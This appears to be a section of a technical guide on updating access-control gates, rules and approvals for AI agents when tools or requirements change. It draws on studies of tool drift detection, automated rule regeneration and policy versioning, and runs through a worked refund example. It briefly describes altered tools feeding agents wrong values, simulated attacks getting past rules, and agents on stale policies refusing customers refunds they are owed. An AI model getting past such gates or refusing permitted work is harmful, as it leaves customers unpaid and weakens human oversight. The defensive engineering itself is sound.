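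Three of the seven tools report weather data, which naturally changes. The answers from a tool that recommends AWS documentation drifted steadily from the original ones and reached the maximum distance on the researchers' scale by day 55. The researchers attribute this to the online service behind the tool but don't know the exact cause. The other three tools changed after the researchers reinstalled their servers at the same version numbers. Those servers specify only a range of versions for a library they depend on, and their error messages had a different form after the reinstallation.

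Chen and colleagues found no evidence of malice in any of these changes. Fresh weather data and reworded errors wouldn't make a refund policy wrong. The study shows that responses can change while a version number stays fixed, but not how often such a change affects what a tool can do.

ProbeID is a method for detecting changes of this kind. It saves a tool's answers to a set of test calls when the organisation first accepts the tool. Before later use, it repeats a secret random selection of those calls and compares the answers. The researchers tried it on 16 agent tasks in which altered tools returned wrong values. These values reached the agent in 15 tasks without the check and in 9 with it, because two of the altered tools gave normal answers to every test call. The agent completed all 16 tasks with and without the check, so measuring task success alone would not have revealed the wrong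 values.

Test calls also can't reveal effects that leave the response unchanged. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a tool that starts forwarding data to an outside service. This is a new disclosure even though the tool's name and arguments are the same, so the organisation has to decide again whether the existing permission covers it.

Testing `issue_refund` is harder than testing a weather tool because every successful call moves money. Chen and colleagues faced a similar problem with a counter that adds to a running total on each call. When their test calls shared one session, even the genuine counter failed to match its own saved answers. With a fresh copy for each test, ProbeID could distinguish a counter that adds one from one that adds two. The retailer could likewise send a refund of 14000 to a fresh copy of the payment system and check the test account's balance to confirm that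 $140 left. It has to check the balance because a response that only repeats the number 14000 would be the same whether the tool reads the amount as dollars or cents.

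## Updating rules and approvals after a change

When a tool changes, the gate keeps enforcing rules written for the old version until somebody updates them. Redoing the whole policy after every release would take too long and could introduce errors into rules that were still correct. The team should instead trace each change to the rules it affects and leave the others alone:

1. Detect the change. Compare the server's current tool list with the copy saved at the last sign-off, and repeat the test calls to catch changes in behaviour.
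2. Find the clauses and bindings it affects. Look up every binding on the changed tool, then every rule that uses a fact the tool supplies. A change to `find_customer`, for example, can break the authentication rule on `issue_refund`. Check broad permissions too, because they may cover a new tool without naming it.
3. Suspend what is uncertain. Block or escalate only the calls whose meaning is in doubt, and have a person handle those cases in the meantime.
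4. Regenerate the affected rules. If only one binding is wrong, repair that binding, as Yu and colleagues do, and keep the rule's other bindings.
5. Compare what the old and new versions permit.
6. Recheck the new version with the structural checks, solver questions and replay used for a new policy.
7. Get approval from the owners of the affected clauses.
8. Publish the policy under a new version number, and cancel approvals that relied on the old rules.

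The second step depends on each rule including its source clause and each binding including its schema version. Without these records, somebody has to reread the whole policy to find out what a change affects.

### When a law or procedure changes

When a requirement changes, the team finds the clause, follows it to its bindings, and continues the same process from the third step. Suppose the invented retailer's head of customer support raises the $200 refund limit to $250. If the team edits only the permission, the new limit has no effect, because a separate prohibition still blocks refunds above $200 without a supervisor's approval. Starting from the clause leads the team to both rules and to the limit in the agent's prompt.

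Some changes don't affect the gate. If the EU extends the 72-hour deadline for reporting data breaches to 96 hours, the retailer has to change a timer and the instructions for the staff who file the report. Other changes may require a fact that no tool supplies yet, in which case a developer has to change a tool before anyone can write the rule.

Laws usually take effect on a known date, so the team can prepare a new policy version in advance and have the gate switch to it that day. If a supervisor approves a refund the evening before but it runs the next morning, the refund should have to comply with the new rule.

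### Regenerating rules automatically

*Secure and Efficient Access Control Framework for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents CSAgent, a system for agents that operate apps and command lines. A language model writes the rules before anyone uses the agent and sorts them by function and by the user's purpose. For example, if the user wants to clean up temporary files, the agent may delete a file only if it is in a temporary folder and old enough. If the user wants to delete a particular file, the request must name it.

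CSAgent's Policy Evolution Framework keeps these rules up to date. When an app changes, its developers give the framework a patch or changelog. The framework generates rules for new functions, regenerates those for modified functions, and deletes those for removed functions. When a rule blocks an action, CSAgent prompts the user to decide what to do. If the user allows the action, the framework treats the rule as possibly too strict. Users can also report actions that a rule should have blocked. The framework analyses logs of this feedback and suggests rule changes, which developers can adopt or edit.

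The main argument for automating this work is speed, since every day of delay leaves refunds wrongly blocked or wrongly allowed. All users of an app also share the same rules, so one correction helps everyone. In tests on command-line and phone tasks, the first set of rules let through 0.11% and 1.21% of simulated attacks, respectively. After one round of revision, the rules let through none. These results show that the framework can close known gaps, but they are weaker evidence about app updates, which the tests didn't involve. They also don't show how much legitimate work the revised rules block.

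Regenerating a rule can change what it permits even if the function hasn't changed. The researchers also had models generate rules for the same function several times at temperature 0, and the average similarity between the results was only about 0.76. The rules were much closer in structure (0.91) than in meaning (0.60). These scores aren't error rates, because two different rules can both be reasonable.

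A changelog entry about `currency` could lead a model to rewrite all the refund agent's rules on `issue_refund`. The new draft could omit the exception for damaged personalised goods or, less noticeably, the $1,000 prohibition. User feedback can also widen access, because people often approve actions they should refuse, as Yan's participants did.

A sensible compromise is to let the model draft updates automatically but require review before publication unless software can show that an update permits nothing new. The team should also compare schemas itself, because developers may leave a change out of the changelog.

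### Telling a narrowing from a widening

Progent already makes this comparison while an agent is working. Let A(P) be the set of calls that policy P allows. Shi and colleagues call a new policy P′ a narrowing of P when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

and an expansion if the solver finds any call that P′ allows and P doesn't. By this definition, a policy that removes a thousand permissions and adds one is an expansion, which is useful because the added permission is the one somebody needs to review.

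*The Same Zero* (2026), which compares the guarantees behind agent defences, classes this property as backed by a theorem, since changes made without approval can only shrink the set of actions the agent may take. But the theorem doesn't show that the original policy was right. If the first version wrongly let the agent refund $5,000, a narrower version may still let it refund $4,000.

If a gate can also escalate calls, its outcomes can be ordered block < escalate < allow, and a new policy widens access when it moves at least one call up this order. Raising the refund limit to $250 moves a $220 refund from escalate to allow, so it widens access. A comparison of the two policies should also include the approver, because letting any support employee approve refunds instead of a supervisor weakens the policy without changing any outcome.

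A solver can also give a misleading answer when a tool changes its units. If the payment server switches from cents to dollars and the retailer keeps the rule `amount <= 20000`, the solver reports no change, but the agent can now refund up to $20,000 without a supervisor. The correct new rule, `amount <= 200`, looks much stricter although it preserves the old $200 limit. The team has to convert both versions to the same unit before comparing them.

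Once the team can tell restrictions from widenings, it can let restrictions take effect as soon as they pass the checks but require two signatures for any widening, for example from the clause's owner and the security team, so that no one who wants more access can approve it alone. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) gives the main reason for treating the two kinds of error differently. People can notice and fix a rule that blocks too much, but they may be unable to undo an unsafe action that a loose rule allowed. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026) similarly separates the software that proposes, decides on and authorizes an action, so that only the deciding layer can broaden what is allowed on its own. That model is conceptual, and Goujon reports no test results.

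A restriction can also block refunds that customers are legally owed. The clause's owner should therefore hear about each restriction when it takes effect, and staff should have a way to pay the affected customers.

### Wider permissions that stop legitimate work

Comparing policies one call at a time isn't enough if calls use up permissions. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) gives the example of an agent that may delete file B once and file A once. The gate checks these permissions in that order and uses the first that fits. The agent can delete A and then B.

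Suppose somebody widens the first permission to cover either file. When the agent deletes A, the gate uses up the first permission, and the remaining one doesn't cover B. The agent can no longer finish its work, but it can delete A twice, which the old policy prevented.

The researchers tested this and other changes on six procedures that the policy had to keep possible:

| Change | Procedures that still work | Allows a forbidden sequence |
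|---|---|---|
| Widen the first permission to cover A or B | 4 of 6 | Yes |
| Add a second permission for A | 6 of 6 | Yes |
| Remove the permission for A | 1 of 6 | No |
| Reverse the order of the original permissions | 6 of 6 | No |

The first change passes two checks that a team might use: the new policy still covers each file, and a test run succeeds when it deletes B before A. Choosing permissions more cleverly wouldn't fully solve the problem either. Suppose one permission covers A or B, another covers A or C, and the agent asks to delete A first. Whichever permission the gate uses for A, it may need that same one for the next call.

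Agenra, the researchers' policy language, includes a check for procedures that a policy change would break. It tries to prove that every sequence of calls the old policy accepted will still work under the new one, tracking how much of each permission the agent has used. The researchers wrote 51 policy changes, of which 21 preserved all the required procedures and 30 didn't. The check certified all 21 and none of the 30. It also certified a real change in Dyad, an open-source app builder, that raised a limit on free messages from five to ten. The researchers don't claim that their 51 changes are typical, and their model of Dyad leaves out some behaviour, such as returning a message to the user's allowance if it fails.

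A policy change can keep every old procedure working and still allow a forbidden action. In another test, an agent could send a report once, with a reviewer's approval. Raising the limit to two preserved the old procedures but also let the agent send the report a second time with approval, which the task prohibited. The team therefore has to check separately that old procedures still work and that the new policy blocks forbidden actions.

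The retailer could have this problem with single-use approvals. Suppose a supervisor approves one refund for a kettle and one for an espresso machine. If somebody then widens the kettle approval to cover any recalled product, the espresso machine refund could use up that approval and leave none for the kettle. The unused espresso machine approval could then allow a second refund for the same machine.

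### Agents and approvals that follow the old version

After the team publishes a new policy, some agents may still be working from the old one. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Deny Without Disabling* with groups of agents whose policy changed during the task. The new policy sometimes prohibited an action that the old one had allowed, and sometimes allowed an action that the old one had prohibited. They evaluated each method 240 times, and in 120 of those evaluations the new policy authorized an action that the task required.

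| Method | Forbidden actions carried out | Authorized actions carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Use the saved copy of the old policy | 120 of 240 | 0 of 120 |
| Reread the policy before proposing an action | 1 of 240 | 120 of 120 |
| Reread, then check the version | 0 of 240 | 83 of 120 |

Rereading the policy solved most of the problem. The added version check stopped the last forbidden action but also rejected 37 actions that the new policy authorized. The check compares several details, including the policy version and the record of where the action came from, so a faulty record can make it reject a permitted action. Elsewhere in the study, agents recorded an action's complete history in only 69% of cases, whereas ordinary software always did. The retailer's gate should therefore record the policy version itself rather than rely on the agent to copy it.

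In a separate test, the researchers submitted proposals based on the old policy. The gate carried out no forbidden actions, but also none of the 120 authorized ones. Giving the agents an error message and one chance to correct each proposal didn't help. When the agents started again from the current policy, they completed all 120.

The gate can reject an outdated proposal but can't replace it with a correct one, because it only checks the calls it receives. If the old policy prohibited refunds on personalised goods and the new one allows them for damaged items, an agent following the old policy will refuse the customer and never propose the refund. The retailer has to give the agent the new policy and have it reconsider the request.

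Outdated approvals need similar treatment. Shivakumar and colleagues tie each approval to a single call, so an agent needs a new approval if it edits an approved report or even produces an identical copy. The retailer should also record the policy and schema versions with each approval. When it publishes an update, the gate can cancel pending approvals that depend on a changed rule or tool and keep the rest. Cancelling every approval would be simpler but would send supervisors many requests they had already answered.

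### Who may change a rule

Schneider and colleagues at Microsoft propose dividing responsibility for policies between tool developers and a central security team. Their Dynamic Security Control Compositor (DSCC) combines the policies of all the tools an agent uses in a session and applies the strictest requirements. Developers write the policy for their own tool because they know best what data it reads and what it affects. But they want the tool to run smoothly, so they have a reason to write loose rules. The central team therefore defines the terms that all policies use, sets minimum levels of protection, and oversees the audit trail.

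When DSCC blocks a combination of tools, it reports which tool policy caused the block. The developer whose work is blocked has the strongest reason to get that policy changed, but only the policy's owner can relax it. At the retailer, the team that wants to use `bulk_refund` couldn't change the refund limits itself.

DSCC also guarantees that adding a tool never loosens the combined rules, so Schneider and colleagues conclude that a reviewer can concentrate on the added tool. The guarantee doesn't cover edits to existing policies. For example, if a developer lowers a tool's data classification from confidential to public, the combined rules may become looser. The security team could prevent that by setting a minimum classification.

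However, strict levels can block a lot of legitimate work. In a test catalogue of 16 policies, DSCC's default mode blocked 79.2% of policy pairs, including every pair with the e-mail policy. Its alternative mode, which allows tools with different classifications to work together as long as sensitive data stays inside the company, blocked 42.5%. Before raising a minimum level, the security team should therefore check which procedures the change would stop. The researchers haven't tested how well the division of responsibility works in an organisation.

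### Keeping every copy the same

The retailer's $200 limit appears in the gate's rules, the agent's prompt and the support runbook, and may also appear on the supervisors' approval screen. If the retailer changes the limit in only some of these places, the agent may tell a customer to wait for a supervisor when the gate would have allowed the refund without one.

In *From Inference Routing to Agent Orchestration*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) avoid such drift by generating all copies from one source file. Their compiler produces settings for model gateways, agent workflows, MCP checks and network controls. When someone changes a threshold in the source, the next compilation updates it in every copy. Each copy also includes the same hash, a short fingerprint of the source file, so monitoring software could find servers still using an old version.

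The researchers call coordination between teams the main cause of policy drift, but they give no measurements. Only the settings for routing requests to models are in production, and the other uses are proposed extensions. Compiling a new copy doesn't install it, so the retailer still has to confirm that every server has received the update. A mistake in the single source also reaches every copy, which makes the checks before publication more important.

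### The new currency field, decision by decision

The invented retailer needs the optional `currency` argument of `issue_refund` for its sales in Britain and South Korea. Software can detect the new field and list the affected rules, but people have to make these decisions:

| Decision | Who decides | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| What happens to calls with `currency` for now? | Engineer on duty | The gate blocks them, and the refunds team pays those customers by hand |
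| What do a missing `currency` and the number in `amount` mean? | Payment team | Dollars by default; amounts in cents, pence or whole won |
| What are the new refund limits? | Head of customer support | £150 and £750, or 300,000 and 1,500,000 won |
| May the refund use a different currency from the order? | Head of customer support, with the compliance officer | No |
| Where does the gate get the order's currency? | Order system team | `get_order` returns it |
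| May the new version go live? | Head of customer support and the security team | Yes, after a trial in log-only mode |
| Which approvals must the gate cancel? | Security team | Pending refunds, but not address changes |

The change affects every rule that compares `amount`. It also affects the rule requiring the customer's agreement, because a customer who agreed to $140 hasn't agreed to £140. The authentication rule and the rule on personalised goods can stay as they are.

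A first draft might require every call to include a currency that matches the order. Replay would show that this blocks all the old refunds, because the agent never had to name a currency before. The team can fix the draft by allowing the agent to omit the field for dollar orders:

```cedar
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"issue_refund",
  resource
)
unless {
  context.facts has order_currency &&
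  (
    (context.input has currency &&
     context.input.currency == context.facts.order_currency) ||
    (!(context.input has currency) &&
     context.facts.order_currency == "USD")
  )
};
```

The rule also blocks the refund if the gate doesn't know the order's currency.

The existing prohibition on amounts above 100,000 must now apply only to dollar orders, or it would keep blocking small refunds in won. But this change removes the $1,000 ceiling for the other currencies, so the prohibitions for pounds and won must take effect in the same version.

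The comparison should show no change for dollar refunds that omit `currency`. It will also show that the agent can now make refunds in pounds and won, which the gate had been blocking. The update therefore widens the agent's access, and both the head of customer support and the security team have to sign it.

Suppose a $640 refund for an espresso machine is waiting for a supervisor when the new version goes live. The gate cancels the request because the refund rules have changed. The agent then rereads the policy and proposes the refund again, and the supervisor receives a new request that shows the currency as well as the amount.
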